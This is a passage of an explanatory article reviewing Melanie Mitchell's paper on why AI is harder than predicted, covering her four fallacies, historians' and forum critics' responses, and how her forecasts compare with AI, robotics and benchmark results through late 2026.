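# Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI is Harder Than We Think" (2021): the four fallacies and how they have held up

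## The paper and its account of AI's booms and disappointments

"Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" is a short paper by the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on why confident predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) keep failing. She posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 26 April 2021 and revised it two days later. She wrote it as a book chapter, and MIT Press published it in 2023 as chapter 10 of *Mind Design III*, an anthology on minds and machines.

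Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research center in New Mexico, and the author of the popular book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). She earned her doctorate under Douglas Hofstadter and worked on how people and programs make analogies, and on genetic algorithms, which solve problems by imitating natural selection.

Mitchell blames overconfident predictions about AI on four mistaken assumptions: that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence, that the same things are easy or hard for people and machines, that programs have, and tests measure, the human abilities they are named after, and that intelligence is all in the brain. She calls these assumptions fallacies, though she does not necessarily mean errors of formal logic.

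In March 2021, a month before the paper, Mitchell listed five fallacies in a talk of the same title that opened a Santa Fe Institute workshop. In the workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) describe the fifth as the belief that one can characterize intelligence "purely", leaving out the limits, biases, strategies and goals of any particular intelligent agent. In the paper, Mitchell made this part of the fourth fallacy.

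### Spring, stall, winter

Mitchell uses the four fallacies to explain a cycle that, in her account, AI has repeated several times since the 1950s. The cycle starts with an AI spring, when researchers get a machine to do something new. They and the journalists who cover them predict that human-level intelligence will soon follow, and governments and companies invest. Then the methods fail on harder or messier problems, the promised products do not arrive, and confidence and funding fall, leading to an AI winter.

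Her first case begins in 1958, when the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The founders of the field made similarly bold predictions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that something close to the robot of science fiction would emerge in 10 or 15 years. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved "within a generation". In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill gave British research funders a very negative report on the field, and in Mitchell's account funding fell sharply in Britain and the United States.

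The second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules that engineers gathered by interviewing specialists at length. Japan spent heavily on its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build AI into a new kind of computer, and the American military research agency DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative. All three had disappointed by the end of the decade. Mitchell, who finished her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The third boom began around 2010 with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on very large datasets, and was still under way when she wrote the paper.

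She gives much the same technical reason for trouble each time. The systems were brittle: they worked in the conditions their builders had in mind and failed unpredictably outside them. With an expert system it is easy to see why. A doctor who dictates rules for diagnosing blood infections states what she consciously knows and leaves out the thousand things too obvious to mention, so the program has nothing to go on when a case turns on one of them. (Mitchell's name for the missing part is common sense.)

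Deep learning replaces hand-written rules with training, which adjusts a network until its outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. Mitchell traces the brittleness of these systems to shortcut learning, in which training rewards the network for using accidental features of the examples that go along with the right answer. In a 2019 study that Mitchell cites, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognized horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. Such a program does well on test pictures from the same collection because they have the same tags, so its makers have no reason to worry until somebody shows it a horse without a tag or a car with one. In Mitchell's account, shortcuts inflate the early scores that people use to make forecasts and also cause the system to fail later.

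### What a historian disputes

The historian of computing Thomas Haigh does not dispute the overconfidence, but he does dispute the winter that is supposed to have followed. Haigh (2023), *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in the main American computing society's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, quotes Simon's 1960 predictions that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade and that the workforce would have more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" and fewer scientists and executives. The society's special interest group for AI had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what should have been the five worst years. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in print through the 1970s.

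Haigh also doubts the usual story about the Lighthill report. British funders commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh, and Haigh finds it unclear whether the report led to cuts elsewhere. In the United States, Congress barred the military research agency in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose, because of Vietnam-era worries about the Pentagon's power over universities. That change would presumably have come even if AI had been going well.

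Membership figures do not settle the matter, because they measure interest, whereas Mitchell's winters are about money and confidence. But they do make it hard to say that the whole field went through a winter. Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories that depended on big military contracts may have suffered.

*How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) fully accepts that the crash of the late 1980s happened and that it began a two-decade slump, but gives a more mundane explanation than Mitchell's. The computer maker DEC had a famous expert system that turned customers' orders into workable configurations, and boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and they found that software for automating expertise required them to hire new experts. This may just be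 the financial cost of brittleness, since rules that cannot adapt need people to keep patching them. Even so, it shows that a technology can work and pay for itself at one large firm and still end in a bust.

If Haigh is right, AI has had one full winter and some narrower setbacks, such as the loss of American funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. That would be weak evidence for a law of recurring cycles. In *Between the Booms*, another column in the series, Haigh describes how lost faith in the dominant approaches during that winter made room for new ideas, and the work that became deep learning continued in those years under other names.

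Mitchell's best-known piece of evidence also needs a correction. Near the start of the paper she quotes Drew McDermott, a Yale AI researcher, who in 1984 asked a conference audience to suppose that "five years from now [funding] collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". In his scenario, startups fail, the money disappears, and everybody renames their research projects. The printed transcript, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*, has "the strategic computing initiative" where Mitchell has "[funding]". That was DARPA's program, and a self-driving vehicle was one of its test cases. McDermott was imagining the failure of that program and its vehicle, but the bracket turns his words into a general remark about money that fits 2020 as well as 1984. The slides of Mitchell's lecture *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2022) have the same bracket, just below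 a 2019 promise about self-driving cars from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla.

Mitchell's more important omission is that McDermott called this a worst case and said he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the same audience that government funding, once started, was likely to continue for a time. Then DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987, and the rest happened much as McDermott had described. So even McDermott was too optimistic when he gave his warning, which arguably supports Mitchell's case more than the trimmed quotation does.

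### The quoted forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts by Simon, Shannon and Minsky were wrong. Their deadlines passed between the 1970s and the 1990s. The newer forecasts in the paper are harder to judge.

Self-driving cars are her lead example. Business Insider had forecast 10 million of them on the road by 2020, and Musk had promised "over a million cars with full self-driving" within a year. Neither prediction came true. But *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling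 Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Driverless cars are now on the road, but there are not many of them. Stumpf (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Other companies also run driverless cars, but Waymo has one for every 250 that Musk promised and one for every 2,500 that Business Insider predicted. The economics are also unsettled. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

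This case supports Mitchell's title well, because driving took years longer and billions of dollars more to automate than forecasters expected. It fits her cycle less well, since self-driving cars missed the 2020 deadline but no AI winter followed.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was right depends on what "human level" means. Large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and then get further training to converse, reason and act) now outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual work but still struggle with some tasks that most people find easy. On a strict reading, Legg was wrong, but he came much closer than Simon did, and a 2008 prediction of "not this century" would be harder to defend today than his.

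Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 statement was a company goal, not quite a forecast. He wanted Facebook to become better than people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. When the ten years ended in 2025, machines were very strong at language, and people disagreed about "general cognition" in the same way as they did about Legg's phrase.

Mitchell also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. It is too early to check those forecasts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same question had produced a date of 2060 the year before. Mitchell would probably say that the experts had caught the enthusiasm of a boom. But if the forecasts of the 2010s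 were badly overconfident, one would expect researchers to choose later dates as they gained experience, and so far the dates have become earlier.

### Falling shares and winters

Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters was "likely to continue". The next year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the spring became the largest yet. Google's cloud business, which sells AI computing to other companies, took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and its operating income roughly tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

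Then, on 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index full of technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' win in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

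A winter in Mitchell's sense begins when the machines stop improving and leads to the loss of sponsors and customers. McDermott's scenario can serve as a checklist: the flagship program collapses, the vehicles fail to roll, the startups go under, the big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Little of that had happened by early December 2026. Waymo, for example, had raised $5 billion in debt in September to expand.

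Alphabet's results show how much share prices and business performance can diverge. Its net income fell 24 percent in the third quarter, largely because it recorded an $8.66 billion loss on shares it holds, compared with a gain a year earlier. Its operating income rose 30 percent in the same quarter. That quarter ended before the November falls, however, so the results don't reflect what customers and lenders did afterward.

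Falling share prices could still help bring on a winter. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to changes in its sponsors' mood: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed very expensive computers, and they had little to sell. The third no longer holds, but the first two largely do. Companies that borrow to build data centers have to slow down if lenders lose confidence, however well the systems work. Such a winter would start in finance, without the technical stall that comes first in Mitchell's account. Roger Schank, also of Yale, described a related route on the 1984 panel. Big companies had hastily formed AI groups from people with little training in the field. When those groups disappointed, he feared, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and the damage would spread from business to research.

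### Reception

The press liked the paper. Discover Magazine's *The 4 Fallacies of Artificial Intelligence* ended with "A fascinating read!", and VentureBeat ran a long summary in May 2021, which Machine Learning Times reprinted as *The Four Most Common Fallacies About AI* (2021). Jim Rutt invited Mitchell back on his podcast to discuss it (Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 036*). Some researchers liked it too. The Brain Networks Laboratory, in *Why AI is harder than we think, by Melanie Mitchell* (2021), recommended it within a day as a good read on what is wrong with current AI research.

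Readers on online forums were more critical. In *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, described the thread on Reddit's machine-learning forum as "pretty harsh". The reviewer was kinder and recommended the pages on springs and winters even to readers who reject the thesis, but thought the fourth fallacy was the weakest part of the paper.

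On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about the risks of advanced AI, Eevee🔹 (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, summarized the argument and found it partly persuasive. Richard Ngo replied that he was pleasantly surprised, "given how much dross has been written on this topic", but disagreed fairly strongly with parts of it. Another user, lukeprog, wanted skeptics like Mitchell to build models and give numbers, and could not tell whether she expected advanced AI sooner or later than the people who had done so. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to "likely to continue", because a forecast of another AI winter can't be proved wrong if it gives no date. Carl Shulman answered that Mitchell occasionally mentioned timelines of a century or more. In March 2023 he added a link to one of her tweets, which he thought looked like "vague backtracking".

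## Narrow success, general ability and what counts as hard

Mitchell's first two fallacies lead people to misjudge how much a result has advanced the field. In the first, people see a machine do one task impressively and conclude that general intelligence is nearer. In the second, they judge how impressive a result is by how hard the task would be for a person.

### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell's paper gives three examples of the first fallacy. Admirers described Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, "a first step into cognitive systems". Somebody described GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence".

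Mitchell's source was probably about GPT-2, a weaker model than GPT-3. It dates from 2019, the year before GPT-3 came out, and appears to be a post on the blog Slate Star Codex that The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* cites as "GPT-2 as a step towards General Intelligence". The slip matters a little because this claim has held up much better than the other two. OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and on to ChatGPT largely by building bigger networks of the same kind, giving them more text, and then training them to converse.

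The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the mistake the first-step fallacy. People assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so they count any improvement in a program as progress toward it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but it can only get closer still by finding a taller tree, and what it knows about climbing doesn't help anyone build a rocket.

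The inference from "the machine does X" to "general AI is nearer" holds only if something behind the success at X carries over to other tasks. That could be the method, if engineers can use the same technique to build a system for a different job, or the skill, if the same system can do the new job with little or no retraining. Deep Blue's skill was useless outside chess, and its method, searching through possible moves, suited little besides other games and puzzles.

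The LessWrong post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that Mitchell underrates how much carries over. Once researchers had built strong chess programs, they could adapt the techniques to other problems that a program can solve by searching a tree of moves. The reviewer's example is how quickly DeepMind got from AlphaGo, which beat a top Go professional in 2016, to MuZero, which about three years later mastered Go, chess and many Atari video games without having the rules built in. This is a good example of a method carrying over, but DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game, so the skill itself did not transfer. Every game also offered a clear score and unlimited practice, which most real-world tasks do not.

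The reviewer also thought GPT-3 was already "kinda general", reasoning that if chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, then GPT-3 is closer to 100% than to chess, counting in powers of ten. The reviewer admits that the chess figure comes from a "dumb heuristic", and the calculation assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single scale, which Mitchell denies. Richard Ngo made the point better in the forum thread that Eevee🔹 started. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But GPT-3's skill carried over at least partly to new tasks, which it could pick up from a few examples in its prompt, and Ngo thought it misguided to deny that this was a step toward general intelligence.

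### The moved paddle and the system "trained on everything"

In a 2021 Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, Mitchell described general intelligence as the ability to learn useful concepts and adapt them to new situations. Her example was a DeepMind program that far outplayed humans at Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. When people moved the paddle up a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly notice, the program could not adapt. In Mitchell's account, it had learned only patterns of pixels, not what a paddle or a ball was. Her host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, had once suggested in print that programs like DeepMind's chess player AlphaZero might go on to do science, and she had talked him out of it. She said the real world lacks the fixed rules and small number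 of possible moves each turn that chess has.

Strogatz reminded her of this in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July 2026). By then an AI system had solved the unit distance problem, a longstanding question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried. Mitchell called the combination creative and said that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get the field this far. But she didn't concede the point about transfer. The Atari program had learned one game, whereas a large language model is "trained on everything", so in a sense the model has nothing to transfer. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what the training data contain, which makes it hard to say whether a given problem is new to the model.

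It's reasonable to worry that a machine may succeed at a task only because its training data contained something similar, but this makes Mitchell's view harder to test. In 2021 a machine could have shown general ability by coping with something unfamiliar. If any success may come from similar training data, it's unclear what a machine could do to show general ability.

One way around the problem is to invent tasks and keep them private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game, which is close to what Mitchell said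 the Breakout player lacked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a headline score of 99.9%, which needs some care. According to MindStudio, which sells AI software, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every company's model to the games, so much of the difference comes from the software around the model. Companies can also practice on the public games. Still, even 62.7% is hard to reconcile with a picture of systems that fail when a paddle moves, because ARC Prize keeps the scored games private and measures efficiency relative to humans.

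The same family of models also works across very different fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in software engineering and computer use and scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. In November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid robot in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model practiced five times on each of ten household and industrial tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes despite these differences, whereas an Atari program could fail after a change of a few pixels.

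A person would also score far higher than 61 out of 100. And some of a robot's skill may come from other software. The AI company Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's main evidence against smooth progress toward general intelligence is now the uneven abilities of AI systems. *Jagged Intelligence*, her essay for The Yale Review, uses the title phrase to describe systems that excel at some problems and fail at others that look much the same. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also do sums, but an AI system's skill at one task is a much poorer guide to its skill at another.

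Her example is a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The small ones still count, so the correct total is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the originals. Those models are now old, but in July 2026 Mitchell said that chatbots would still write a coherent short story and then often fail in odd ways when she and her colleagues asked questions about it. Even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

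Whether the jaggedness is shrinking is a question that researchers can at least try to measure. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index. For each task *i*, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. This gives *z*ᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people, which they cap at a limit such as plus or minus 3. With *N* tasks and an average of *z̄*, the index is the spread of these numbers:

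*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

A model that is equally good or bad at everything has an index of zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, which lowered the index to 0.91. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer this only as a worked example, and two tests are too few to show a trend. Scores are also capped at 3, which hides some of the unevenness, because a model that proves theorems beyond any living mathematician gets the same score as one that beats nearly everybody.

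Mitchell asked whether machines that took over pure mathematics would be on their way to taking over everything, or whether it would be like 1997, when a machine beat the best human chess player but this didn't lead to similar success in other fields.

The comparison with Deep Blue seems wrong in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that now do research mathematics also write software and run robots. But there is a good reason why mathematics might progress faster than other fields. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practice on millions of problems and quickly find out which attempts worked. Mitchell pointed out that even physics, perhaps the science closest to mathematics, has open-ended questions that nothing like a proof can settle.

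She also warned that a system that can do the tasks in a job may not be able to do the job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said, as she remembers it, that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would take all the jobs within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI can beat doctors on benchmarks for reading scans. This is a more practical form of the first-step fallacy, and progress since 2021 has done less to weaken her warning about it.

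### Moravec's paradox

The second fallacy is judging machines by what people find hard. Moravec's paradox comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

His explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold what he called a billion years of experience of how the world works and how to survive in it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and humans haven't mastered it yet. On this view, reasoning feels hard because people are new to it, not because it is especially difficult in itself. Seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution has had far longer to refine them. Someone who forecasts AI progress by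 how much effort a task takes people is then partly measuring how long ago our ancestors acquired the skill, which is little help in working out how to program it.

Mitchell finds the mistake in a remark by Herbert Simon, who said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time needed to recognize your mother. If so, AI researchers can skip perception and start with reasoning, as many early researchers did. She sees a similar view in a 2016 rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

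Ng's rule deserves a bit more credit than Mitchell gives it. Simon dismissed fast, unconscious perception as uninteresting, while Ng bet that deep learning would be good at it, and he was right about recognizing speech and images. But the rule was a poor guide to what came next. Some of the most striking AI results of 2026 are on mathematics problems that took people years, and no robot can yet match the split-second adjustments a person makes while carrying a full laundry basket downstairs.

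DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, in which players silently act out a word or phrase, is much harder for AI. The game takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Mitchell agreed, and wrote in 2021 that these abilities were far beyond any AI system.

Charades and five other activities show how the picture has changed since then. The ratings are rough.

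| Activity | For people | For machines in 2021 | For machines in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Easy | Hard | Mostly easy |
| Research mathematics | Very hard | Very hard | Much easier than for people |
| Go | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Charades | Easy | Out of reach | Probably mixed |
| Household work | Easy but tiring | Very hard | Hard, improving fast |
| Driving | Fairly easy with practice | Hard | Works in some cities |

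In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded sidewalk. Of these, AI has since progressed most at conversation. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the paper, and in her Yale Review essay Mitchell writes that AI can converse on seemingly any topic. Moravec's account gives no obvious reason why conversation should have become easy so long before walking through a crowd. A simpler explanation may be that people have written down an enormous amount of what they say to each other but almost nothing about how they walk.

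Mathematics fits Mitchell's claim well now, but it didn't quite fit when she made it. She listed "solving complex mathematical problems" among things that are relatively easy for machines. That was true of calculation and some kinds of search, but research mathematics was hard for both people and machines. In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems very quickly, and research mathematics became one of the best examples of something hard for people that turned out to be easier for machines.

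The charades rating is inferred from the skills the game needs. The language part has become much easier. The acting part needs a body, or at least a convincing animation of one, and a good sense of which gesture the other players will understand.

The paradox holds up best in household work. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported a test in which four general-purpose models controlled simulated robots (*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*). They beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialized model at handling things, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognized a pot but grabbed it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly with both hands only after the testers told it to hold the handles, an instruction few people would think to write down. Abdullahi's *China’s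 GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* quotes the view that many chores that look simple are among the hardest for robots.

### Is the paradox true?

The LessWrong reviewer agreed with Moravec but thought Mitchell was lecturing people who already knew about the paradox. In the reviewer's view, it explains why early attempts at computer vision failed, and modern researchers have learned the lesson. That may be true of robotics laboratories, but Mitchell's examples from Ng and DeepMind were only about five years old when she wrote, and Ngo, who worked in the field, called the paradox "important and underrated".

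Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, makes a more serious objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He writes that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, like playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright a picture is, and nobody talks about them because they are boring. Many others are hard for both, like predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and researchers mostly don't work on them. If you ignore those two groups, the only tasks left are easy for one and hard for the other, so the result is bound to look like a paradox.

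He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in a tiny world with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or medicine also needs common sense, which believers in the paradox usually count as hard for AI. So reasoning wasn't easy for AI after all, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities that reasoning depends on.

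The best reply to these objections is that Mitchell's argument depends only on a weaker claim than the paradox, namely that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty. Narayanan's four groups of tasks support that claim. So does a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by Morris and colleagues, which found that in knowledge work, how hard people thought a task was did not correlate with whether AI could do it. But Mitchell sometimes makes the stronger claim. In July 2026 she told Strogatz that "hard things are easier for machines and easier things are harder", and all of Narayanan's objections apply to this as a general rule.

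Narayanan goes too far when he writes that the paradox has no predictive power. Two days after Mitchell posted her paper, Ngo drew a prediction from the paradox: if chess and Go had turned out to be easy, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are too. Bill Benzon objected in 2022 that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. His objection was sensible, and similar to the one Mitchell had made to Strogatz about AlphaZero, but it turned out to be wrong for mathematics.

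The paradox does mislead people into assuming that today's hard problems will stay hard. Computer vision was a standard example until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Narayanan notes that most of the ideas behind that breakthrough existed before Moravec's book. He worries that people now take false comfort in the same assumption about robots.

Housework may not stay hard for robots for long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General-purpose language models took the top two places in its ranking. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that, if the recent pace holds, the best system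 will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Dreyfus would have objected to extrapolating so far from three months of progress, but assuming that housework will stay hard is also a forecast.

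## Naming programs and tests after human abilities

Mitchell's third fallacy is to take words for human abilities, such as "understand" or "read", too literally when people use them to describe what machines can already do. Any forecast about AI starts from such a description.

### UNDERSTAND and G0034

In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later imagined an AI winter at the 1984 panel, published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a critique of his own field. McDermott ridiculed three bad habits of AI researchers and admitted to having them himself, according to a blog post of the same title (Paine, 2009). John Haugeland reprinted the critique in 1981 in *Mind Design*, the anthology series in which Mitchell's paper later appeared.

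One of the habits was the wishful mnemonic. A mnemonic here is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for, and it is wishful when it describes what they hope the code will do. If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, people who read the code may believe that it understands something, even though the name doesn't affect how the program runs. McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be fooled. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of understanding. Mitchell's paper quotes his remark that, until then, the researcher is "merely begging the question".

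Mitchell found similar language in how companies describe their products. IBM claimed on its website that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, said that in one match the program "thought it would win" only toward the end.

McDermott's renaming removes little from Silver's remark but almost everything from the claim about Watson. If G0034 replaces "thought", Silver's remark still means that AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at each move, and that the estimate became high only late in the match. DeepMind could check this, and could also check how good the estimates were by counting how often AlphaGo won from positions it rated at 80 percent. The remark loses only the suggestion that AlphaGo knew what a match was or cared about winning. But if G0034 replaces "understands" in the claim that Watson understands context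 and nuance in seven languages, almost nothing is left except that Watson accepts text in seven languages.

In *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a LessWrong reviewer thinks that researchers can keep their shorthand. The reviewer finds it easy to translate "AlphaGo's goal" into a more exact phrase about what AlphaGo's training minimizes, and would rather have better science reporters than a new vocabulary. This is a good defense of Silver but not of IBM, because no reporter garbled IBM's claim. Mitchell anticipated this defense, arguing that shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think without their noticing. She gives no evidence for her claim about experts, and the reviewer reasonably wanted her to treat the two audiences separately.

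### How a test score becomes a headline

Mitchell extends McDermott's point to benchmarks. Researchers collect a set of questions to measure a broad ability, then name the set after that ability. Her examples are the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). The researchers typically get a human score by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to answer the questions. When a model beat such a score, CNN ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

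The tasks were much narrower than their names suggested. In the original SQuAD, every question came with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the answer was always a string of words in that paragraph. A program could answer many of the questions by finding the phrase that best matched the question, but we wouldn't call a person who could do only this good at answering questions.

A model may not even have the narrow skill, because it may be using a shortcut. Mitchell cites *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, a task also included in GLUE. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program can get this right without working out who paid whom, by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In a standard training set, 2,158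 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to steer a program away from it.

McCoy and colleagues looked for three shortcuts of this kind. For each, they generated 10,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer on half of them. They tested four models that had all scored well on the usual test, including Google's BERT, one of the best at the time. The models were almost always right where the shortcut worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it failed. BERT got 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Guessing would have scored 50%, and accuracy this far below chance suggests that the models were consistently applying the wrong rule.

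BERT's failures are not evidence about the models of 2026. Even in 2019, McCoy and colleagues reduced the failures by adding examples like those in their test to the training data, so the problem was at least partly in the data.

The kiwi problem raises the same worry about a newer test. It comes from a variation on GSM8K, a set of school word problems meant to measure mathematical reasoning. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may have learned to use every number in the question, which usually works in schoolbooks. Mitchell still cited the kiwi study in The Yale Review in June 2026 but gave no results for newer models, so the study is better evidence about the test than about current AI.

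### Right answers and wrong rules

Mitchell's group has looked for this gap in more recent models, using puzzles based on ARC, François Chollet's predecessor to the ARC-AGI-3 games. In each puzzle, a few pairs of colored grids show a rule, such as "keep only what is inside the largest rectangle", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

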